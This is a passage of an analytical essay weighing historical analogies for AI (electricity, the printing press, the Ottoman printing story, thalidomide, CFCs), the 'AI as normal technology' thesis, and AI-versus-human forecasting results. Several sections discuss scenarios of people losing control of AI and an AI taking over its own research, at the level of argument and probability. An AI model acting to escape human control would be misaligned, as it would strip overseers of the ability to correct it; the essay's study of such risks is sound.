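In 1990, David used the history of the dynamo to explain why productivity was growing slowly even though businesses had bought a great many computers. That history suggested it was too early to be disappointed. By 1999, he and Wright could add that the electric motors driving individual machines had spread between 1899 and 1914 at almost exactly the rate at which computers later increased their share of the services American firms got from their equipment.

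They warned readers not to make much of the resemblance between the two curves, which they thought was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign that the same causes are at work. The history does not "say anything whatsoever about the future pace of the digital computer's diffusion", because that pace depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make. This warning applies the relevance test to the analogy, and it comes from the field that produced the analogy. The reason for the dynamo's delay carries over, but it can't be used to predict how many years a delay will last.

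The dynamo was a useful guide to the lag before computers showed up in productivity growth, but a poor guide to the growth that followed. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, as the comparison had led some people to hope, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s, after about a decade. The higher growth that began in the 1920s had lasted into the 1970s.

Barriers to reorganisation can also give way quickly. Video calling was widely available for years while most office workers still commuted to meetings. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic moved millions of them online within weeks. Firms changed because they could no longer carry on as before, not because they had started learning faster. American factories had come under similar but milder pressure when immigration closed and wages jumped. If AI gives some firms a large enough advantage, their competitors may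 come under the same pressure. Someone who compared AI to video calling instead of electricity would expect long periods of slow adoption interrupted by sudden change.

The reply is that video meetings changed where people worked more than how they worked. Most firms kept their departments, managers and procedures, while a hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses would have to change far more. This seems right for hospitals, but it is less convincing for a start-up that organises itself around AI from its first day and has no old structure to replace.

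### Electricity did not invent its successor

The most important difference between electricity and AI is what each does for research. Electricity helped people invent things, as general-purpose technologies do, because cheap power made it more worthwhile to look for better machines and factory layouts. But people still had to come up with the designs, and AI can propose some of them itself.

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which Pope thought could speed up research sharply. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and said that people still set the research priorities.

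These are the companies' measurements of their own products. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude was leading, and no outsider has repeated the measurement. Both companies also benefit from appearing to be ahead.

An independent test was less favourable. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that they had given agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter presented early evidence from two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases are very few, and the "yet" in the title leaves open that agents may manage it later. The result also fits the companies' claims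 of intern-level ability fairly well, since an intern may be able to do the engineering without being trusted to handle the research question.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general reply, which doesn't depend on how good the agents are. They argue that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology and "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". A little arithmetic shows the strength of this. Suppose a fraction *f* of the time a project takes is work that AI can speed up, and that AI does that part *k* times faster. The project then takes this share of its original time:

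(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

A hospital might need ten years to bring a new diagnostic system into general use, with two for development and eight for trials, approval, training and new procedures, so *f* is 0.2. If AI made development a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over eight years. Even infinitely fast development would save only two years.

The same formula gives a different answer inside an AI company. If 80% of the time it takes to produce a better model is research and engineering that AI can do ten times faster, the work takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so progress is about three and a half times as fast. The remaining 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run or for new chips to arrive, soon becomes the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the company doesn't need a regulator's approval to change how it writes code, its procedures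 are recent, and the people who would have to adapt to the tool are the ones who built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is therefore strong about hospitals, courts and schools, but weaker about how capable the systems in a few laboratories could become while everybody else is still adapting. They said in 2025 that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself. The 2026 figures don't refute that, but the companies' claims, if they hold up, have made it harder to say so confidently. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

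### How much should slow adoption change anyone's mind?

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Some invented numbers illustrate how strongly the adoption surveys can support a claim.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI's large effects will take decades and that they will take only years. If they take decades, the chance of seeing shallow adoption in 2026 is, say, 0.9. If they take years, it is 0.3, since by now firms should be reorganising in earnest. The surveys then show shallow adoption. The probability that the effects will take decades becomes:

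(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

So the evidence moves this person from 50% to 75%, because the ratio of 0.9 to 0.3 triples the odds. Someone who began at 10% would end at 25% and still think rapid change was likelier. Tripling the odds again for every new survey would be a mistake. Three independent pieces of evidence this strong would take someone from 50% to about 96%, but three surveys of the same shallow adoption mostly repeat one piece of evidence.

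The 0.3 is debatable. It suits someone who expects fast change to show up steadily, with a few more firms reorganising each quarter. But many people who expect rapid change think it will come after AI begins to improve itself, and that offices will look much as they do now until then. Even if they are right, they would expect to see shallow adoption in 2026 with a probability of perhaps 0.7. With that figure, the same surveys raise the probability of slow change from 50% to only 56%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same survey and learn very different amounts from it.

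Now suppose the claim is that people will keep control of AI, and that someone again starts at 50%. If AI stays controllable, the chance of shallow adoption in 2026 is still 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is perhaps 0.8, because a firm that is slow to rewrite its procedures would be slow whether or not some later system escapes its makers. The gap of 0.1 allows for the extra time that slow adoption gives people to find and fix problems. The calculation is the same:

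(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The surveys raise the probability that the claim about speed is true to 75%, but they raise the probability for the claim about control to only 53%. Both results depend on invented numbers, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make an hour and a half of chatbot use a week strong evidence about whether anyone could switch off a system far more capable than today's.

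In their guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their arguments about the economy and about safety "don't overlap much", so a reader can consistently accept one set while rejecting or remaining undecided about the other. Their economic case is about barriers to diffusion. Their safety case is mainly that people can control AI without first making it share their goals, and that such control doesn't look especially hard to achieve. Someone who cites the forty years it took to electrify factories as a reason not to fear losing control of AI is using the economic case to support a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor defend with different arguments.

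## Does the printing press show that AI should not be stopped?

Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead with AI doesn't depend on how fast it spreads. In the March 2023 post that likened AI to the printing press, he expects great disruption and wants to take the plunge anyway. He offers the comparison as advice, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea what changes it would bring.
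2. It brought immense good, including the scientific and industrial revolutions, along with great upheaval.
3. Going ahead with it was still right.
4. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either.
5. So we should go ahead with AI.

The conclusion follows only if AI is likely to turn out about as well as the press did. Cowen thinks it is, and writes in Marginal Revolution that the good "will considerably outweigh the bad". But that is a long-term forecast, and his fourth premise is that nobody is good at making those.

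He has other reasons that don't involve the press. He thinks the calm most living Americans are used to will end whether or not anyone builds AI, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. He also thinks AI might help with other threats to humanity's survival. He expects China to go first if the United States waits, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

Cowen has made this comparison several times. In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, he wrote that stopping or even slowing the printing press or electricity would have been a mistake. His essay for The Free Press, *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues, according to its editor's summary, that AI cannot and will not be stopped, any more than fire, the press, the car or the internet could. If this prediction is right, there is little point in advising anyone not to stop AI.

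### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, but it would not be sensible to conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

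Alexander then tries to build a better argument for Cowen. One version is that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everybody. Alexander counters that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. This account of prehistory is shaky, since Neanderthals, for example, interbred with our ancestors. But Alexander uses it to show that counting past cases can't decide the question until someone argues for one set of cases over the other, which Cowen hadn't done. He doesn't mean it as a forecast.

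Even at face value, a hundred harmless inventions wouldn't bring the risk down to zero. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something will happen next time when it has happened *s* times in *n* tries:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1%

A 1% chance of killing eight billion people would justify expensive precautions. The historical record also could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study the record.

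The number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how likely each one is, so it also doesn't help Cowen's argument to point out that extinction is only one of many. The starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want to buy uranium. Listing a hundred such possibilities, one of which is that the aliens kill us, wouldn't make the chance of that 1%.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction from AI and complained that Cowen gave no number, only the phrase "distant possibility". He added that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But the answer then depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the weakness he had just found in counting scenarios. "AI kills everyone" gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is that it doesn't, and one third if the options are that it kills everyone, does serious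 but limited harm, or does neither. So total uncertainty doesn't support Cowen's low estimate, or any high one.

In his response to Cowen's post, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about the press and nearly every other invention of the last ten thousand years, and thinks that today's society is usually too slow to allow new things. He disagrees about what people can predict. Someone who watched early humans tame fire could not have foreseen railways, but could have correctly guessed that humans would harness more and more of nature and push other animals aside. Mowshowitz makes a similarly general forecast that if people create something much more intelligent than themselves, which also works faster and can copy itself, it will probably end up in control, whatever the details.

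Suppose exactly one of a hundred detailed stories about the future of AI will come true, and each has a 1% chance. If thirty of them end with people losing control, the chance of losing control is 30%, even though Cowen can dismiss any one of the stories as unlikely.

Cowen asks himself whether anyone would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Mowshowitz responds that if everyone must fly eventually, he would want to work on the plane's safety first. Similarly, he argues that competition with China may force the United States to go ahead, but that this would make the risk worth accepting without reducing it.

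### What Cowen can still say

Cowen's distrust of elaborate predictions survives these replies. He makes fun of the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories", and he has a point. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has nine steps, and a reader finds each of them 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance that they all hold is 0.8 multiplied by itself nine times:

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

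If each of the nine steps is 90% likely, the conclusion is only about 39% likely. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Cowen adds that disaster is easier to describe than the many ways it might be avoided, so people who keep thinking about the subject tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This seems a fair warning to anyone who claims to be nearly certain of doom, but it doesn't make the chance tiny. Mowshowitz would say that many routes lead to the same bad ending, so the failure of one nine-step argument doesn't rule out the others.

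Cowen's second defence uses the press as a counterexample to the rule that people should halt any technology whose long-term effects they can't foresee. In a May 2023 column that the Star Tribune carried, he wrote that he was skeptical of arguments that, "if applied consistently", would also have hobbled the printing press or electricity. But people who fear losing control of AI usually argue from the possibility that it may become an agent with aims of its own, not from that general rule. Nobody had a reason like that to fear the press.

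Cowen relies on forecasts more openly in the November column. He says that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, and that it is more likely to lower the total risk to humanity than to raise it, though he admits that nobody can measure this scientifically. He may be right, but he can't reach these conclusions from the "radical agnosticism" he recommended in March. The comparison with nuclear war isn't an argument against restraining AI, since governments have spent decades negotiating treaties to limit nuclear weapons.

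He also notes that market prices show no sign that investors expect doom. He argues that a trader who expected it could profit during the turbulence beforehand. This argument holds only if the turbulence comes well before the end and enough investors have thought about the question for prices to reflect their views.

### What the press did to Europe

Cowen's history is roughly right, although economists have found it hard to detect the press's effects in figures for whole economies. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared cities instead. Printers had set up in 205 cities by 1500. Over the next hundred years, cities with early presses grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities, but they had grown no faster in the century before.

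Printers might have chosen cities that were about to boom. To check, Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. At first only a few people there knew how to cast movable type, and printing spread outwards as they and their successors moved away. Towns near Mainz were therefore more likely to get an early press for reasons that had little to do with their prospects, and they hadn't been growing unusually fast before printing. This comparison also showed that printing had a large effect on city growth.

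Dittmar thinks much of the benefit came from practical books. Printers sold hundreds of textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to work out interest, exchange rates and profit shares. Ports gained most, presumably because traders there had the most use for these skills. The advantage was modest in other cities, and Dittmar couldn't rule out that it was due to chance.

There is also evidence of harm. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, also used distance from Mainz and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. An earlier version, Rubin (2012), put the effect at 52 points in 1530 and found that it weakened over the century, as politics and the wider spread of printing came to matter more. Luther's writings sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Religious wars followed the Reformation, and early printing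 cities in Germany and the Netherlands grew rather slowly. Leiden, a famous publishing town, lost a third of its people after a Spanish siege. Dittmar suggests that the conflicts printing helped to spread may have cancelled out some of its economic benefits.

These studies support Cowen's second premise, but they can't show that the press was worth the wars, since city growth mostly measures where people chose to move. Cowen is probably right that hardly anyone today would undo the press, but he may overrate its role. New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) names him among the people who do. Europe had been printing for more than two hundred years before the Enlightenment, which suggests that other causes also mattered a good deal.

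His first premise also holds up fairly well. Rubin recounts that the Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered prayer books, crusade propaganda, and indulgences, the certificates of remitted punishment that Luther later attacked. It would hardly have been so keen if it had known what printing would lead to. Some people did see the danger. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon who told his flock, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." As a Catholic priest in England, he wasn't far wrong. But the press was no longer new by then, and people remember warnings that came true more readily than those that didn't.

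The bigger difficulty for Cowen's third premise is that Europe recovered from the wars. The survivors and their descendants still had the books, and they could judge that printing had been worth the harm. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz worry that AI could kill everyone, and the history of printing contains nothing like that. The comparison can't justify going ahead with AI unless extinction is first ruled out, or shown to be very unlikely, on other grounds.

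### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

The Ottoman Empire is supposed to show the harm of holding back the press, in contrast to Europe. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, said in Lex Clips' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024) that the Ottomans banned the press for 200 years, though only for Arabic, and people could still print in Latin or Hebrew. He had assumed that the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, but Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told him that the ban had also protected a powerful corporation of calligraphers. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Al Olama had warned a business forum that governments which overregulate AI could share the Ottomans' fate.

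The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubts that there was a ban. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the "rumor" that two sultans prohibited printing to early modern European writers, who blamed the lack of Ottoman printing on some Ottoman failing. Ottomans adopted the rumor in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. Schwartz argues that the surviving sources don't support it. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, carried her summary in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), within weeks of his post about Gutenberg.

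There may have been narrower limits on printing. Roger Pearse's *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009) quotes an early European report that the Ottomans thought their scriptures would stop being scriptures if printed. It also mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one reference to a ban was about non-Muslims printing in the language of their rulers.

The delay was real, whatever caused it. Sultan Ahmed III approved a Muslim-run press in Istanbul in 1727, and his decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. The press worked, with interruptions, until 1742, but Schwartz's *Book history, print, and the Middle East* dates the real growth of printing in the region to the nineteenth century, about 400 years after Gutenberg. If the sultan's enthusiastic permission did so little to speed up printing, a lack of permission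 can't have been the only obstacle. Perhaps few readers wanted printed books, or scribes were serving them well enough. The Ottoman case would then be an example of slow adoption, like the factories that took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and would be weak evidence about the effects of a ban.

Even if the ban had happened as LeCun describes, his lesson wouldn't easily apply to restrictions meant to prevent harm. In the 2024 clip he used the calligraphers to ask whose jobs people were trying to protect by regulating AI, and the story suits that question. By 2026 he was using the printing press to argue against harm-prevention restrictions too. In June, TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he had compared an American block on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models to banning the printing press. In a speech at a UN event, transcribed in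 Doug Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called limits on access for security reasons "akin to medieval obscurantism".

Protecting scribes from competition is a bad reason to restrict a technology, but keeping a weapon recipe from a terrorist would be a good one if the technology made such recipes much easier to get. LeCun answers that people greatly overstate this danger. The argument depends on whether he is right, and the Ottoman example provides no evidence about that.

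### Technologies that people held back

Cowen's examples are more accurate than LeCun's, but they are poorly selected. Fire, the press, electricity, cars and the internet are all technologies that people kept and were mostly glad to have. A fair list would also include some that people restricted and were glad to have restricted.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, wasn't satisfied with the evidence that it was safe and kept asking for more, though she didn't know what the danger was. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies around the world. Very few were born in the United States, where the company had only handed out samples. Decades later the agency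 approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls, so the world didn't lose a useful drug because of Kelsey's delay.

The other case is chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, gases that manufacturers began using around 1930 because they were much safer in refrigerators than the poisonous or flammable gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Every country eventually joined, and production of CFCs has almost stopped. This is evidence against the claim that the world can't stop a profitable technology.

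Neither case shows that people should stop AI. Companies soon had substitutes for CFCs, but it is hard to see what could replace AI. Kelsey only had to keep one product out of one country, while Cowen worries about a rival racing ahead. Mowshowitz himself thinks that most of the technologies societies have suppressed were good ones. A fuller list would probably still support going ahead with most new inventions, with exceptions when someone can point to a specific danger.

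Even for the press, there were usually options between a full stop and no limits. English governments licensed printing for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near monopoly on it. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) describes a study of these rules by Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law. He found that the people who had real influence over the rules had both money and a direct connection to the technology, and that preventing monopoly and censorship required the involvement of a broad range of groups. The press that Cowen would accept "in a heartbeat" was regulated, at least in England, though few people would want those licensing laws back.

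### Large models as cultural technologies

Some scholars compare AI to printing to explain what kind of technology it is, and they make claims that others can check. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, argue that large models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that other people have gathered.

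The least obvious comparison is with markets. Someone who buys bread doesn't need to know about the harvest, the cost of fuel or the baker's rent, because the price sums them up in a single number. The price is useful even though it leaves nearly everything out. Farrell and colleagues think a large model summarizes the text it learned from in a similar way. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

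Their comparison serves as a hypothesis, and it leads them to expect several things:

- Models should be most accurate about whatever is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, which may make culture more uniform.
- People who produce information and the companies that distribute it should fight over the proceeds, as writers and publishers always have, and the few companies that own the models will have an advantage.
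- Making the models bigger should not turn them into intelligent agents.

Researchers can test whether models make writing less varied by setting many people the same writing task, letting half of them use a model, and comparing how much the results vary in each group. Farrell and colleagues don't claim to know the answer. They suggest that several models with different perspectives, made to argue with each other, might increase variety instead.

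LeCun describes language models much as Farrell and colleagues do. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his view that they spread knowledge, as print did, and don't generate it. He concludes that governments shouldn't restrict access to them. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies tempered print with editors, peer review and libel law, which came about only because people worked hard for them over a long time. People who agree that AI is like print can therefore disagree about what to do, depending on what they think went well after Gutenberg and whether they think it would have happened anyway.

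The prediction about agents has attracted the most criticism. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a post by Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among the four, who says that the models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems" and that they offer stored intellect where others see creative intelligence. Anthropic's experiment, in which Claude had a rhyme word ready before it began the line, is evidence against the claim about planning, at least on a small scale. LeCun, who shares much of Shalizi's view, conceded in the UN speech transcribed by Doug Belshaw that language models can invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. "Stored" therefore does not seem to describe everything they do. Shalizi could reply that these inventions only reorganise what people already knew. But then "stored intellect" would no longer be useful for predicting what such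 a system will be unable to do, which was also the problem with the parrot comparison.

According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of one of her talks, the psychologist Alison Gopnik would revise her view if a system could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. Today's software agents do some of this. They run code, look at what happened and try something else, but they usually work only inside a computer, and what they discover usually doesn't change the underlying model.

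After Gopnik's talk, several people in the audience worried that she was underestimating the risks of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She answered that she didn't mean to play down the stakes, and that stories about runaway machines distract people from the regulation they need. She has a point, since a technology can do enormous harm without being an agent. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks before 2008, which reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the trouble building up in housing.

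Improvements in the models haven't changed the four's views much. In August 2025, Henry Farrell acknowledged the progress but kept his position in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in Programmable Mutter. In May 2026, he and Shalizi repeated in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The *Science* article is more careful about AI in general. It accepts that an artificial system could in principle one day perceive, act and set goals as people do, since human brains do, and it treats how to handle such a system as a separate debate.

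## Is "AI as normal technology" an analogy at all?

Someone who compares AI to the printing press names one specific technology, and a historian can check the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "AI as normal technology" doesn't name one, although the second sentence of their essay mentions electricity. In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that the statement "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it.

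The description classifies AI as a normal technology, much as a biologist classifies whales as mammals, so it isn't an analogy. Anyone can check it by looking at how AI systems behave now. The prediction does use analogy, because Narayanan and Kapoor draw on past technological revolutions to form a hypothesis that later events can test. The prescription is advice about how to treat AI, so it isn't an analogy either.

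People can accept one part and reject another. If AI is a tool in 2026 but something else in 2036, the description would be right and the prediction wrong. The critic oliviahelens calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", yet thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, mostly because AI is *not* normal.

The essay also contains an ordinary analogy, about how far ahead to plan. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. At the start of the first Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. This is sensible advice if the next stage of AI is as distant as electricity was then, but someone who thought it might be five years away wouldn't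 choose the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time, so the analogy illustrates that rejection but can't support it.

### "Almost tautological"

Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" to contrast their view with the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence. Many readers took it to mean that nothing much would happen. The two replied in a September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, that they don't mean mundane or predictable. For example, most observers failed to foresee how common AI companions would become. They also said that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, and they admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

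The guide reduces the thesis to a causal claim, that a long chain of events connects an improvement in AI to any effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who agrees with this already holds the normal-technology view. They call it "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it "almost tautological", and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the thesis.

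The claim that technologies do most of their harm when somebody uses them, and that governments have many chances to prevent that, is too weak to show that the risk from AI is low. It is also true of nuclear weapons, and nobody concludes that they are safe. The claim may not be true of every technology, since a virus can escape from a laboratory that never meant to release it. People who worry about losing control of AI fear something similar.

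Narayanan and Kapoor do make stronger claims. They think that AI's economic effects will take decades, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible depending on how people define it, and that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment. If these claims are true, the danger is much smaller. But someone can accept the economic claim without accepting the other two, which is easy to miss because the guide defines so broadly who subscribes to the thesis.

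"AI as Normal Technology" has "the unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". It points out that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. A reader who finds the normal-technology view obvious has therefore learned very little about whether it is right.

Another limit is that Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the "median outcome" and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. Suppose someone lists a hundred equally likely futures from best to worst, and AI kills everyone in the worst ten. The median future is still fine. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the median whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%.

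"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how likely AI is to be normal technology, and on how bad things would be if it isn't.

### Forecasting elections and wars

Narayanan and Kapoor did make predictions that could prove wrong. They think human limitations are severe enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few tasks, such as chess, and they named two tasks in which they expect no such gap. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. The other is persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

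Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the error that remains however good the forecaster is. The usual way of scoring forecasts makes this exact. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best possible use of the available information gives an event probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*, the forecaster's average score is:

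*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Skill can shrink the first term on the right, (*q* − *p*)², to zero, but it can't shrink the second, which is the irreducible error. If the better team wins a football match 60% of the time, a perfect forecaster scores 0.24, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that trained teams have already made the first term small on geopolitical questions.

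AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most things people care about predicting are like the football match, so AI will become only slightly better than the best humans. Scott Alexander doubts that geopolitical forecasting is so close to its limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he compares sports with questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In sports, smart humans score about 0.04 Brier points better than guessing 50% every time. Metaculus's professional forecasters score 0.13 better, which leaves them at about 0.12. Nobody observes the true probability, *p*, so the only way to find out how much of the remaining error is irreducible is to see whether anyone does better.

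Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. He first attacked the prediction in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the *AI 2027* team. He argued that forecasting has no fixed "human level". Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), and in 2020 to teams of them. He compared placing the limit at the current record to seeing the fastest human run at 25 mph and concluding that nothing can go faster.

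Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never treated human ability as fixed. People get better by using tools, including AI, so progress in AI can improve human performance as well as the AI's. This is a fair reply to Alexander's point about biology, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute, because a human team that may consult the best AI can always match it by copying its answer. The original wording, which allows the team "simple" tools, keeps the prediction testable.

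### What the forecasting tournaments found

Between January and April 2026, Metaculus ran a nearly fair comparison of professional and AI forecasters. Ten professionals and the best AI systems from a larger tournament answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus pooled each side's answers into a team forecast. The AI team scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

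The professionals forecast better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven analyses, the professional team had won every such comparison up to then.

Other results from the summer are at least as good for AI. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, and that the results fitted parity better than outperformance. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human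 forecasters*. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Some people doubt that the AI systems do their own forecasting. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems are given the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but the worry is reasonable, because a system that copies the price relies on the bettors' judgement.

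Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the benchmark as it stood on 11 August. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the market price they were given. None, including the median superforecaster, beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This is some support for Narayanan and Kapoor, since a market price is roughly what they had in mind, a large group of people with a simple tool for combining their views. Some of the traders, however, are now bots.

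The forecasting prediction has held so far, because matching human forecasters isn't "meaningfully" outperforming them. But the evidence is only a loose test of the prediction. The Metaculus tournament covered geopolitics but also included questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. In the Metaculus Cup, AI systems competed against individuals, while the prediction is mainly about teams. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than stringent contests. Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't set a date for the prediction or specify what margin would count as meaningful.

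Alexander called forecasting "a great test case" and admitted that he hadn't found a decisive refutation of the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*. If AI reaches the level of the best humans and stops there, he thinks, the paper may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for a while. If AI keeps improving, the same may happen with other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. AGI Friday disputes that the test is so important. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The experts he consulted still thought it worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change in the law would affect crime.

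The prediction also covers only accuracy, but lower cost and greater speed can change the world too. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

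Telling the Future adds that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, which for one question included reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that heavy computation gives no decisive advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. The tournaments suggest that computation helps more than that contrast implies, though they don't refute the argument.

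### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

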